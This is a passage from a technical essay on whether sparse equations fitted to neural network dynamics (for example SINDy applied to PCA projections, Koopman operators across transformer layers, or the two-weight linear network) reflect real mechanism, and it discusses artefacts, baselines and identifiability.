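For u = 0.1 and K = 4.0025, the roots are 4 and 0.0025, so one weight has magnitude 2 and the other 0.05. u and K don't determine which is which. Reversing the signs of both weights also leaves u and K unchanged, so four different networks share these values.

The missing information is the sign of D, because K and u give only D². Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, use the product and the signed imbalance to obtain a² = (D + √(D² + 4u²))/2 and w² = (−D + √(D² + 4u²))/2. The sign also determines where training ends. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) points out that the signed value identifies one of the infinitely many pairs with the right product if both weights start positive. The network that starts at a = 2 and w = 0.05 finishes near a = 2.20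 and w = 0.91, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones.

None of this affects a forecast of u unless someone intervenes on a particular weight. Before any intervention, u and K are identical in the two networks. Halving a in the network with a = 2 and w = 0.05 changes K to about 1.00, and the output then rises at a rate of about 1.95. Halving a in the swapped network leaves K near 4.00, and the output rises at a rate of about 7.80.

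The ambiguity also matters when the network has several inputs. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, in which w becomes a vector with one entry per input and a remains a single number. The network's function is then the vector aw, and its movement at right angles to w has a speed proportional to a² alone. This factor is 4 if a is 2 and w has length 0.05, but 0.0025 if the magnitudes are swapped. Kunin and colleagues find that when a² is much larger than the squared length of w, aw turns towards the right direction well before its length has adjusted.

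### Grading the two equations

The four claims from the previous section come out quite differently for the two equations.

| Claim | du/dt = 4u − 2u² | Equations for u and K |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of recorded data | Exact for runs with a = w > 0 | Exact for every run, with four terms, but two variables replace two weights |
| Prediction on new data | Exact for new runs with a = w > 0, and up to 20 times too slow in the example above | Exact from any start |
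| Effective equation | Only for interventions that keep the weights equal and positive | For any change to the weights whose effect on u and K is known |
| Mechanistic explanation | No, since neither term identifies a weight | Incomplete, since K combines the weights without distinguishing them |

The equations for u and K pass the check that runs reaching the same values by different routes then continue identically, but the two-term law fails it. As fitted, neither those equations nor the two-term law would predict the effect of changing the target, because the target is hidden in their coefficients. With a target of 3, the two-term law would become 6u − 2u². The derivation separates the influence of the architecture and starting weights, captured by K, from that of the task, which enters through the slope of the loss. Marcotte and colleagues make the same separation in general.

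The equations for the weights themselves, da/dt = 2w − aw² and dw/dt = 2a − a²w, can provide a mechanistic explanation because they describe what each part does. Each weight grows or shrinks at a speed proportional to the other. These equations also have four terms, though they need a library up to degree three. The equations for u and K can be derived from them in a few lines, but they can't be derived from the equations for u and K.

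### From two weights to 720

Replacing two weights with two variables does not reduce the number of quantities to track, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ask when a smaller set of variables can be closed, and prove that this happens exactly when any two settings of the weights that give the chosen variables the same values also give them the same rates of change. In the two-weight network, the pair (u, K) meets this condition, but u alone does not.

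Wang and colleagues' larger example is a network with one input and 240 hidden ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight w and adds a bias b. If the result is positive, the unit multiplies it by an output weight a and adds it to the network's output. Otherwise, the unit contributes nothing. Each unit has three parameters, so the network has 720. They trained it on three inputs, −1, 0 and 1.

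The units fall into groups according to which of the three inputs switch them on. All units in a group receive the same error signals, which enter through two shared numbers p and q:

da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa

From these, the product aw changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + qwb. Averaged over the group, this rate depends on the averages of a² + w² and wb. Their rates bring in the average of ab, whose own rate brings in the average of a² + b², and no further averages appear. Each group therefore has a closed set of five averages, which also determine the outputs on the training inputs and hence p and q. With a single active unit and no bias, the equations reduce to the two-weight equations, where u is the average of aw and K is the average of a² + w². As in the two-weight case, information is lost because the averages don't separate a² from w² or b².

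The units fell into three groups, so 15 averages replaced 720 parameters. Wang and colleagues integrated the 15-variable and 720-parameter systems from matching starts up to t = 0.17, and the outputs differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. This agreement confirms the derivation of the 15-variable equation, which nobody fitted to data. An approximation that held the learning operator at its initial value drifted away from these outputs over the same period.

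Wang and colleagues also varied the width from 60 to 1,920 units, with 36 random starts at each width. The same reduced equation applies at every width, so only the initial averages differ. As the networks grew, their outputs converged on a common curve. This is close to what Ross requires of a minimal model, because the derivation shows why the details of individual units make no difference.

Among other conditions, the result requires that no unit switch on or off for any training input during the run. A unit that switches changes group, and the averages do not contain the individual weights needed to tell when this happens or how much it changes each group's averages. Wang and colleagues checked that no unit switched in their example. They do not claim that five averages form a closed system for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

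The saving also depends on many units sharing a group. If the 240 units occupied more than 144 groups, there would be more averages than parameters. The 15 averages determine the outputs only on the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any smooth, exact set of summary variables that reproduces the network's output for every possible input needs at least two variables per unit, or 480 here.

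In *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) gives a similarly restrictive exact result for a network with two matrices in place of the two weights and a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. From a random start, the product of the matrices has probability zero of obeying its own closed equation that is valid for every loss, compared with probability one for two single weights. Tao notes that this does not rule out approximate closure, or a simpler equation for one particular loss.

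SINDy could in principle recover the 15-variable equation. With 15 variables, a library of terms up to degree two has 136 functions, and each rate uses at most 14 of them. But the analyst would first have to choose the right averages. PCA on the weights would not find them, because it produces only weighted sums of the weights, and all five averages are built from squares and products.

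## Checking whether the projected coordinates support an equation

PCA can also produce a regular pattern from data that contain none, and a sparse regression will then fit a simple equation to that pattern. Before interpreting an equation, an analyst should check for such artefacts, for important variables that the projection discarded, for a rule that changes during the recording, and for simple baselines that predict just as well.

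### Oscillations in pure noise

Imagine a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions that takes 1,000 steps, each in a new random direction. Nothing about this path is periodic. Yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that PCA turns long walks of this kind into cosines. For a walk of n steps, the kth component is close to

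z(t) = A cos(πkt/n)

and its share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²). That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so a two-dimensional plot captures about three-quarters of the variance of a process with no low-dimensional structure. The plot shows a smooth parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

Now rescale time so that the walk lasts from s = 0 to s = 1. Differentiating the cosine twice gives

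d²z/ds² = −(kπ)²z

which is the equation of a frictionless spring. If an analyst gave SINDy the first component and its velocity v, the fit would return dz/ds = v and dv/ds = −9.87z. This law has two terms, a tiny error and an obvious physical reading, and it describes noise.

The cosines come from geometry. In so many dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. This holds for every such walk, and PCA depends only on the distances between points, so it gives the same picture every time. The algebra shows where the spring comes from. PCA finds the eigenvectors of a matrix whose inverse, apart from the end rows, has rows of the form −1, 2, −1. Each component u therefore satisfies

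−u(t−1) + 2u(t) − u(t+1) = μu(t)

for some constant μ. The left-hand side is the second derivative in discrete form, with its sign reversed. SINDy has rediscovered the equation that defines the components, which contains no information about what moved the point.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 training steps. In the middle of training, the projected paths were almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance. They attribute this extra variance to drift in a consistent direction. Removing the drift would not remove the artefact, because a constant drift mostly affects the first component, and the others behave like those of a random walk without drift.

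They also trained a linear classifier, whose component variances looked more like those of a random walk inside a bowl, where a pull towards the bottom eventually balances the random steps. PCA still gives oscillating components in this case. If the pull removes 0.1% of the distance to the bottom at each step, the walk is hard to distinguish from one without the pull for about the first 500 steps. This doesn't mean that training is random, since the loss does fall. But cosine-shaped components would appear whether or not the weights obeyed an oscillator law, so they are no evidence for one.

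Activations carry a similar risk. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's finding in neuroscience that PCA produces "phantom oscillations" from signals that only vary smoothly, or that share a shape but start at different times. Dyer and Kording also note that jPCA, a variant designed to look for rotations, can find rotations that do not exist, so switching methods does not necessarily help. If the updates that a transformer's layers add to the residual stream pointed in unrelated directions, the stream's path through the layers would be a random walk with a few dozen steps in thousands of dimensions, the setting in which PCA produces cosines.

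### Ways to tell a law from an artefact

Forecasting quickly shows that the spring law fails, provided the analyst keeps the original axes. PCA computes the first axis from steps the walk has already taken, and new steps are nearly perpendicular to it. In the walk of 1,000 steps, the first component swings from about +14 to −14 step lengths. The spring law predicts a full swing back to +14 over the next 1,000 steps, but the walk typically moves only about 0.3 step lengths along that axis, so the identity baseline, which predicts no change, is much more accurate.

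A second walk also barely moves when projected onto the first walk's axes. But if the analyst recomputes PCA for the second walk, the same spring law reappears, which looks like a successful replication. Test runs should therefore use the axes from the original fit.

The components can also help identify phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on data about atomic nuclei, notes that in phantom oscillations each component usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The networks' internal representations of proton number did not fit this pattern, because their first two components separated even numbers from odd ones. An even–odd split alternates at every step, which is the highest possible frequency, so in a phantom oscillation it would have explained the least variance.

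Stronger evidence comes from a measurement that does not involve PCA. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. With a moderate number of training tasks, the networks first learned a general method that worked on new tasks, then specialised in the tasks they had seen. When they applied PCA to the networks' outputs over training, the second component fell and then turned back up. A random walk would also produce a turn, so they treated theirs as meaningful only because it coincided with the point where the error on unfamiliar tasks stopped falling and began to rise. That point moved from about 3,300 training steps with 46 tasks to 34,400 with 512, and the turn moved with it.

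Their first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, far less than the 76% for pure noise. A high share of variance is therefore poor evidence that a projection has found real structure. Carroll and colleagues also got fairly different curves from evenly spaced checkpoints than from checkpoints concentrated early in training. An equation fitted to such curves could depend on the spacing, so it is worth repeating the fit with other spacings.

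A surrogate-data test is a more systematic check. The analyst generates many artificial trajectories that share the ordinary features of the real one, such as its length, smoothness and step sizes, but lack the law in question. The analyst then runs each surrogate through the entire procedure, including the PCA, the library and the cutoff. Suppose 300 of 999 surrogates yield an equation at least as short and accurate as the one from the real trajectory. The p-value is then (300 + 1)/(999 + 1), or about 0.30, and the equation's brevity and accuracy are no evidence that the network follows it.

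The difficulty lies in choosing what the surrogates should preserve:

- Shuffling the recorded *states* destroys their smoothness. Almost any smooth trajectory beats these surrogates, including a random walk, so the test proves very little.
- Shuffling the *steps* and adding them up again from the same start is much better. It keeps the smoothness, the endpoint and hence the overall drift, but breaks any dependence of each step on the current position.
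- Even shuffled steps can mislead if the real steps shrink during training, because the shuffle spreads the large early steps across the whole run. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that full training runs resemble a walk whose steps shrink exponentially. The surrogates should then keep each step's size in its place and randomise only the direction, or shuffle within short stretches.

If the optimizer uses momentum, successive steps are correlated, and the surrogates should reproduce that correlation too. A network that outperforms all of these surrogates is doing something a random walk does not, but the fitted equation might still describe it incorrectly.

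### When the discarded variables matter

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tested whether a projection preserved a property of the full system. They trained a digit classifier with about 50,000 parameters and compressed each snapshot of its weights into a single number, based on its distances from the other snapshots. With large learning rates, two runs that start almost identically separate exponentially fast. They accurately estimated the separation rate, called the maximum Lyapunov exponent, from these numbers, so the projection had preserved this property.

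This does not mean that the number obeys an equation of its own. A smooth equation dz/dt = f(z) cannot produce oscillation, because z would have to rise and fall through the same value, and f(z) allows only one direction of change at each value. At large learning rates the number fluctuated irregularly, so no such equation could reproduce it. A discrete-time equation could reproduce the fluctuations, but only if each value determined the next.

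In the 1960s, the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out what generally happens to a system's equations when an analyst drops some of its variables. The remaining variables still obey an exact equation, but its right-hand side has three parts. One depends on their present values; another, called a memory term, depends on their past values; and the third depends on the initial values of the discarded variables.

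A small invented example shows where it comes from. Suppose a closed system follows

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + y(k)
y(k+1) = 0.8y(k) + 0.04x(k)

and the analyst records only x. Applying the second equation repeatedly expresses y in terms of earlier values of x. Substituting the result into the first gives

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.04[x(k−1) + 0.8x(k−2) + 0.64x(k−3) + …] + 0.8ᵏy(0)

where the sum runs back to x(0). The bracket is the memory term. It appears because x influences y, and y passes the influence back later. The final term looks like noise to anyone who did not record y.

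Standard SINDy fits only the part that depends on present values. This works well if the discarded variables settle quickly, because the memory then fades before x has changed much. Here it fades by only 20% per step. PCA selects for variance regardless of how quickly the variables change, so it can discard a slow variable that has a small variance but still affects the others.

Now compare two runs that both start at x = 1:

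| Starting y | x at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |
| 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.29, 0.197 |

Runs like the one in the top row follow x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) exactly, so an analyst who recorded only those runs would have no reason to suspect a missing variable. The law fails from the other starting point, much as the one-variable law for the two-weight network failed when the weights were unbalanced.

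An analyst can test whether the projected coordinates determine their own future by finding moments in the recordings when the coordinates nearly coincide and checking whether their next values nearly coincide too. If the next values often diverge, the coordinates do not determine their own future. Only moments from different runs, or from well-separated times in one run, are informative, because neighbouring moments in a smooth recording have similar futures anyway.

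This check is more direct in a neural network than in most laboratory systems because the analyst has recorded the discarded coordinates and can test whether they predict the equation's errors. Leftover error in a brain recording might be measurement noise, but a network running without randomness has almost no such noise. Its error must come from missing variables, missing inputs, an inadequate library of candidate terms or a rule that changes over time. If one discarded component predicts most of the error, it probably belongs in the equation.

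Adding past values to the library is another option. In the example, a single extra lag is enough to eliminate y altogether:

x(k+2) = 1.3x(k+1) − 0.36x(k)

This holds from any start. In the two-weight network, the analyst can also recover the missing quantity K from the rate at which the output changes, unless the output is already on target. So if adding lags markedly reduces the error, that is good evidence that the original equation lacked a variable. If the error doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that no variable is missing, because the recordings may not include any starts where the missing variable matters. Runs like the one in the table's top row would pass all three tests.

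Lags are less practical across the layers of a transformer. Projecting 2,048 numbers to three discards 2,045 directions, and even if only a few dozen of those matter, a 36-layer network may have too few layers to supply the lags. Choosing better coordinates would help more than adding lags.

### One equation for many layers

A closed system may still not follow a single rule across depth, because each transformer layer has its own weights. An equation fitted to all depths at once averages over different rules.

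The average can be misleading. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and three layers each multiply it by 1.2 before three more multiply it by 0.8. It rises to 1.73 and falls back to 0.88. A least-squares fit to all six transitions gives x(ℓ+1) = 0.97x(ℓ), a slow decay, although no layer multiplies the quantity by 0.97. The equation predicts a final value of 0.83, fairly close to the true 0.88, but it predicts 0.91 after three layers, when the true value is 1.73.

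Fitting the early and late layers separately would reveal the problem, since the coefficients would disagree. The analyst can also include the layer number ℓ in the library and let the coefficients vary with depth. But separate fits leave less data for each equation, and depth-dependent coefficients add terms. If every layer needs a different equation, the analyst has a list of approximations to the layers rather than a common law.

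Recurrent networks avoid this difficulty because they apply the same weights at every step. So do looped transformers, which pass the state through the same block several times. Gradient descent on the full dataset at a constant learning rate, as in Jiménez-González and colleagues' experiments, also follows one fixed rule, although its state is the network's weights. It makes more sense to look for a single governing equation in these systems than in the layers of an ordinary transformer.

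A recurrent network follows a fixed rule only once its weights stop changing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) tracks recurrent networks as they learn to imitate processes that jump at random between hidden states. Early in training, the network's projected hidden state settles at a single point. After an unstable period, it moves around an orbit sustained by noise. An equation fitted at the early stage would miss the orbit, and one fitted to the trained network would need the noise as an input. The orbits are unlikely to be PCA artefacts, because the rate at which the networks switch between outputs shifts to its final value at about the same stage.

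### Predicting better than no change

An equation with low prediction error may be no better than a trivial guess, particularly when it predicts the state from one layer to the next. If the residual stream has length 100 and a layer's update has length 5, predicting no change gives an error of about 5%.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* studies seven language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The inputs were 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, the study fitted one linear operator, limited to 100 independent directions, to all the transitions between layers. It then used the operator to predict each layer's state from the true state at the previous layer. Errors are relative to the length of the state being predicted, so a guess of all zeros has an error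 of 1.

In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and a state of 2,048 numbers, the accuracy varied greatly with depth:

| Transition | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.48 |
| Transitions between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to layer 36 | 0.73 |

The other six models also reached about 0.99 in their interior layers and did worse at both ends. The study concludes that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear except near the input and output.

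The study defines "variance explained" as one minus the squared relative error, so it compares the error with the length of the whole state, not with how much the state changes. Any part of the state that passes through a layer unchanged counts as explained. A few very large coordinates that stayed constant through the middle layers could bring the figure close to 1, even if the operator predicted everything else badly.

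The more useful comparison is therefore with the identity baseline, which the study reports for five randomly chosen subjects:

| Prediction for the next layer | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Linear operator | 0.190 |
| No change | 0.245 |
| Best nonlinear kernel | 0.64 |

The operator reduces the baseline's error by about 22% overall and by 20% to 25% on each subject. It consistently captures some of the transformation, but much less than one would expect from the 0.99.

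The study gives the baseline's error only as an average over depth, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the interior layers or mostly from the first few, where the state changes most and "no change" is a poor guess. If it comes mostly from the first few, the operator would add little to the baseline in the layers where it appears to work best.

The improvement might also shrink on new questions. The study does not mention setting any questions aside when measuring the error, and the operator was fitted to the data, while the identity baseline has nothing to fit. In a split-half test, operators fitted separately to two halves of a subject's questions had main directions similar enough to match the halves correctly 97% of the time. So the operator reflects something stable about each subject, but this test does not measure how well an operator fitted to one half would predict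 the other.

The kernel result is weak evidence that the layers are linear. A kernel method describes each state by its similarity to the recorded states, in the hope that the dynamics become linear in that description. All ten versions in the study did worse than predicting no change, and several did worse than predicting zeros. But the best version used the narrowest kernel in the study, so a narrower one might have done better. The study also did not include a short polynomial in well-chosen coordinates, which is a different kind of nonlinear model.

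Poor accuracy at the two ends doesn't establish nonlinearity either. The study fitted one operator to all 36 transitions, most of which lie in the interior, so the fit favours the interior. The first layer could be linear and still score badly if its matrix differed from the shared one. Fitting an operator to that transition alone would help settle whether it is linear. The study suggests separate operators for blocks of layers as a next step.

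The shared operator is not a sparse governing equation, because it acts on 100 directions at once and mixes them. A much larger margin over the baseline would not change that. The study also did not run the operator forward over several layers, so errors could not accumulate. Of the four claims set out earlier, these results support compression of recorded data, but they do not show that the operator can forecast a run.

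The operators do contain information about subject matter. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject and the one whose operator had the most similar main directions belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with about 24% by chance. Reaching 72% required comparing many directions, while using only one gave 44%. The study acknowledges that simpler summaries that ignore the dynamics, such as a subject's average state, might do as well, but it did not test them.

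A fairer score would measure how well an equation predicts the update, x(ℓ+1) − x(ℓ), instead of the whole next state. The identity baseline, which predicts no change, would then score zero. An analyst should also compare the equation with a rule that adds the same average update at each layer for every input, which captures the drift common to all inputs but no dependence on the state. For weights during training, the corresponding rule is to repeat the last step, which can be hard to beat when the weights drift steadily or the optimizer uses momentum. An equation that beats these rules on held-out inputs over several consecutive steps captures some dependence on the current state that they lack.

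## Whether sparsity is evidence of mechanism

When an equation with only a handful of terms forecasts new runs and beats the simple baselines, researchers often treat its brevity as a sign that it describes how the system really works. Rowan and Doostan's *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 16 works on finding equations from data. All 16 treated sparse equations as interpretable, and only two also discussed what the terms meant physically.

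There is a reasonable argument for trusting short equations. Laws of physics tend to be short. *From inverse problems to neural operators* treats this as "an empirical fact", but allows that scientists may also favour simple equations because they are easier to use. Short equations are also rare among the candidates. With three variables and 20 library functions, there are 60 possible coefficients and about 10¹⁸ ways to choose which of them are non-zero. Only about one in three billion of those choices has exactly seven non-zero coefficients, so an accurate equation with seven terms seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

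But this calculation assumes that the analyst fixed the coordinates and the library in advance, and that no other short equation fits equally well. The analogy with physics is also loose. One layer of the smallest GPT-2 model contains about seven million weights, so its exact rule is long. A few summary variables might still obey a short equation, but the brevity of physical laws is weak evidence that they do.

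### Rotating the axes

The number of terms in an equation depends on the axes. Take two quantities that decay independently:

dx/dt = −x
dy/dt = −3y

This system has two coefficients. Now rotate the axes by 45°, so that the new coordinates are u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2. Substituting gives

du/dt = −2u + v
dv/dt = u − 2v

The trajectories are the same, but there are now four coefficients and the apparent mechanism has changed. Someone who inferred the mechanism from the terms would conclude from the first pair that the two quantities do not affect each other, and from the second pair that each affects the other.

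Nonlinear terms multiply faster. The system dx/dt = x², dy/dt = 0 has one term. After the same rotation, it has six:

du/dt = dv/dt = (u² + 2uv + v²)/(2√2)

With ten coordinates instead of two, a typical rotation turns that single x² into 55 quadratic terms in each of ten equations.

The decay rates of 1 and 3 in the linear example do not change under the rotation, because they come from the system's eigenvalues, which do not depend on the axes. They are therefore safer to interpret than the number of terms. Linear systems are also easy to write with few terms. A system of three variables can have nine coefficients, but if its eigenvalues are real and distinct, it needs at most three when the axes lie along its eigenvectors. Dynamic mode decomposition makes this kind of change of axes, so its separate modes are not evidence of separate parts in the network.

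### Straightening the flow

Curved coordinates can simplify almost anything. By the flow-box theorem, any smooth system has coordinates near any state that is not a fixed point in which its equations become

dz₁/dt = 1, and dz₂/dt = … = dzₙ/dt = 0

These coordinates are defined using a surface that cuts across the flow. Each nearby state lies on a trajectory that crosses the surface, and the crossing point gives z₂ to zₙ, which stay constant along the trajectory. z₁ is the time since the crossing, so it increases by one per unit of time. The construction works equally well for a pendulum, a chemical reaction or a network trained by gradient flow on a smooth loss, so we can't tell from the one-term equation which of them produced the data.

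For example, the equation dx/dt = x(1 − x) describes growth that levels off at 1. Let z = ln(x/(1 − x)). Then dz/dx = 1/[x(1 − x)], so dz/dt = 1. The nonlinearity is now in the formula that recovers x from z, x = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In the two-weight network, changing coordinates can make the misleading law and the correct one look identical. For outputs between 0 and the target of 2, the misleading law, du/dt = 4u − 2u², becomes dz/dt = 1 if z = ¼ ln(u/(2 − u)). The correct law, du/dt = (2 − u)√(D² + 4u²), also becomes dz/dt = 1, with a more complicated formula for z. The whole difference between the laws is then in the formulas for z.

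An analyst should therefore count the complexity of the map together with that of the equation. The total is not perfectly objective, since it depends on which functions one treats as basic, but it does include any complexity the analyst moves into the map to shorten the equation.

The theorem has limits. It does not apply at fixed points, and a single flow box cannot cover a system that keeps returning to the same states, because z₁ only ever increases. Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, works through a case near a fixed point. The original system has three variables and 14 terms. Restricting it to the two variables that matter in the long run leaves 11 terms, and a further change of coordinates leaves eight, if one ignores terms above third order:

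du/dt = v + λu − u(u² + v²)
dv/dt = −u + λv − v(u² + v²)

In polar coordinates r and θ, only three terms remain: dr/dt = λr − r³ and dθ/dt = −1. When λ is positive, the system settles into a circular orbit of radius √λ. These terms determine whether the oscillation exists, how large it is and whether it is stable. But most systems in which a steady state gives way to a small, stable oscillation reduce to nearly the same form, so finding that form would reveal little about the parts involved, as with the class I neurons.

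### Coordinates learned together with the equation

Champion and colleagues trained their autoencoder ten times on the same Lorenz data, changing only the random starting weights. Two runs produced equations with 7 terms, two produced 10, one produced 11 and five produced 15 or more. All ten models explained more than 99% of the variance in the data and its derivatives. The 10-term equations had the lowest error, but Champion and colleagues highlighted a 7-term one because it had the fewest terms.

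They could check that choice because they had generated the data from Lorenz's equations, which also have seven terms. To match the equations they found to Lorenz's, they shifted one variable and rescaled two. This removed a constant from the third equation, restored a missing term in the second and brought the main coefficients close to the true ones (27.7 instead of 28, for example). With a language model, there would be no known equation to aim for. Even on a simulated video of a pendulum, only five of the ten runs found the correct equation.

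The seven coefficients are only a small part of the model. Based on the layer widths that Champion and colleagues list, the encoder and decoder together have about 21,000 adjustable parameters. The map does not need to be that complicated, because they built the 128 measurements from six fixed patterns, weighted by the three Lorenz variables and their cubes. An analyst who recovered those patterns would have a short map as well as a short equation, which would be far more convincing.

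The autoencoder must also reconstruct the measurements from its coordinates. This requirement stops it from discarding awkward variables, but it does not rule out straightened coordinates, which preserve all the information. The Lorenz example avoids that problem because its trajectories keep returning to the same region.

### The axes of the residual stream

In a transformer, the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Each component reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged, given small changes to the normalisation steps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that the stream has no "privileged basis". An equation that is sparse in the stream's raw coordinates could therefore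 be dense in an equivalent network.

This argument is about the architecture, and training may still favour some axes because common optimizers scale the step for each weight separately. The argument also doesn't apply to the hidden units of an MLP, because the activation function acts on each unit individually, so rotating them would change the output. A sparse equation in those units would be harder to dismiss as a product of the axes.

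PCA removes some of the arbitrariness because its directions rotate with the stream, but they still depend on the data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on different kinds of text and compared the third principal component of each version with that of a common reference. The cosine between the two components was above 0.98 for general text but 0.84 for a model trained only on safety examples, an angle of about 33°. If the axes in the linear example above turned by 33°, cross terms with coefficients of about 0.9 would appear. A different mix of training text can therefore change the list of terms even if the network's computation has a stable form in some other coordinates.

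The stream is also unusually prone to the flow-box problem because a run passes through the layers only once, from first to last. Liu and colleagues found that, after PCA, states from different layers occupied distinguishable zones, arranged in order of depth. A flexible encoder could learn to use the layer number as z₁, while the other coordinates identified the input. As long as different inputs lead to different states, the equation dz₁/dt = 1, with the other coordinates constant, would then fit perfectly but describe nothing about the network except that it has layers.

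### When several equations fit the same data

Even with fixed coordinates, more than one equation may fit the data. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) shows that the equation is unique exactly when no function of the allowed type equals zero at every recorded state but not everywhere. If F fits the data and such a function H exists, then F + H fits too. Conversely, if two different functions of the allowed type fit, their difference is such an H.

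The answer depends on which functions the analyst allows:

- For linear equations, it is enough that the recorded quantities are linearly independent.
- For polynomials of any degree, the data must not all lie on a curve or surface that a polynomial can describe.
- For arbitrary continuous functions, the data must come arbitrarily close to every point in the space.

No realistic recording of a network meets the last condition, so uniqueness always depends on restricting the library.

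When several equations fit, the shortest can be the wrong one. Scholl and colleagues give an example from the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water:

∂u/∂t = −6u(∂u/∂x) − ∂³u/∂x³

One solution of the Korteweg–de Vries equation, ∂u/∂t + 6u(∂u/∂x) + ∂³u/∂x³ = 0, is a solitary wave of height c/2 that travels at speed c without changing shape. This wave also satisfies ∂u/∂t = −c(∂u/∂x), so a sparse regression on data from this wave alone would tend to select the one-term equation. Adding a second wave of a different height would reveal the mistake, because it would travel at a different speed and no single c would fit both.

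Ding's oscillator can mislead an analyst in the same way. Set λ = 1 and record only runs that have already settled, so that u² + v² = 1 throughout. The true eight-term law fits these data perfectly, and so does

du/dt = v, dv/dt = −u

With a library of terms up to degree three, the columns for v, u²v and v³ are linearly dependent on the circle. If the software breaks the tie in the usual way, by choosing the smallest coefficients, the first regression gives

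du/dt = 0.67v + 0.33u²v + 0.33v³

A cutoff of 0.4 then deletes the last two terms and leaves du/dt = v, while a cutoff of 0.3 keeps all three. No cutoff recovers the true law. When pushed out to a radius of 1.5, the system spirals back to 1, but both fitted laws predict that it will circle at 1.5 forever.

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, show that this problem affects a large class of systems. If a system conserves some quantity, subtracting the recorded value from that quantity gives a function that is zero along the whole trajectory. Adding this function to the equation changes nothing on that trajectory, so no trajectory of such a system can determine its law among all analytic functions, a broad class that includes polynomials, exponentials and sines.

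They prove that the Lorenz system does not have this problem. Its chaotic trajectory traces out a set of dimension slightly above two in a three-dimensional space, which is enough to determine an analytic law uniquely. They note that benchmarks for discovering equations consist largely of chaotic systems, which may have hidden how often the problem arises elsewhere. The successes of Champion and colleagues and of Ding on the Lorenz system are therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on a network that settles down or conserves a quantity.

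A restricted library and more varied runs can restore uniqueness. In the two-weight network, gradient flow conserves a² − w² = D. Any polynomial that is zero throughout a run with non-zero D must contain the factor a² − w² − D. A polynomial that is zero throughout two runs with different non-zero values of D must contain both factors, so its degree is at least four. The true equations for the weights have degree three, so a cubic library and two suitable runs would be enough to identify them, given accurate derivatives.

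Preferring simple equations does not remove the need for such runs. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that a method that rewards sparsity converges towards simple laws when several fit, and reaches the true law if only one is possible. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, add that noise can prevent any reliable conclusion about uniqueness, and they give thresholds for judging when it does. In a network, discarded variables could affect the fit much as noise does.

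### Short equations that nobody can interpret

Suppose now that the data do single out one short equation. Rowan and Doostan argue that its brevity still would not make it interpretable. They imagine fitting the displacement d at the end of a beam as a function of the force F that bends it:

d = pF − qF²

An engineer can interpret the equation because they know about beams. They recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer when it bends a long way. They also know not to trust the equation beyond F = p/2q, where it predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less. If F is instead the hours a student spends studying and d is the student's exam score relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the terms represent, or whether the downturn is an error or a real effect of exhaustion.

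An equation in the principal components of a residual stream is much closer to the exam case than to the beam case. The relation that Wasilewski and colleagues fitted falls between the two, because its variables have a known meaning but nobody has derived its terms.

Rowan and Doostan's next example is an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid. Three of its terms describe familiar processes: the current carries the substance along, the substance spreads out, and it reacts. The fourth is proportional to |∂c/∂x|c. This term is simple, and the equation might predict well, but no known process corresponds to the term. They contrast this with a formula that uses nested logarithms and exponentials to give the energy stored in a deformed material. Nobody could understand that formula at a glance, but engineers know what it is for because the theory of materials already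 uses stored energy. Rowan and Doostan would call it interpretable even if it were a large neural network.

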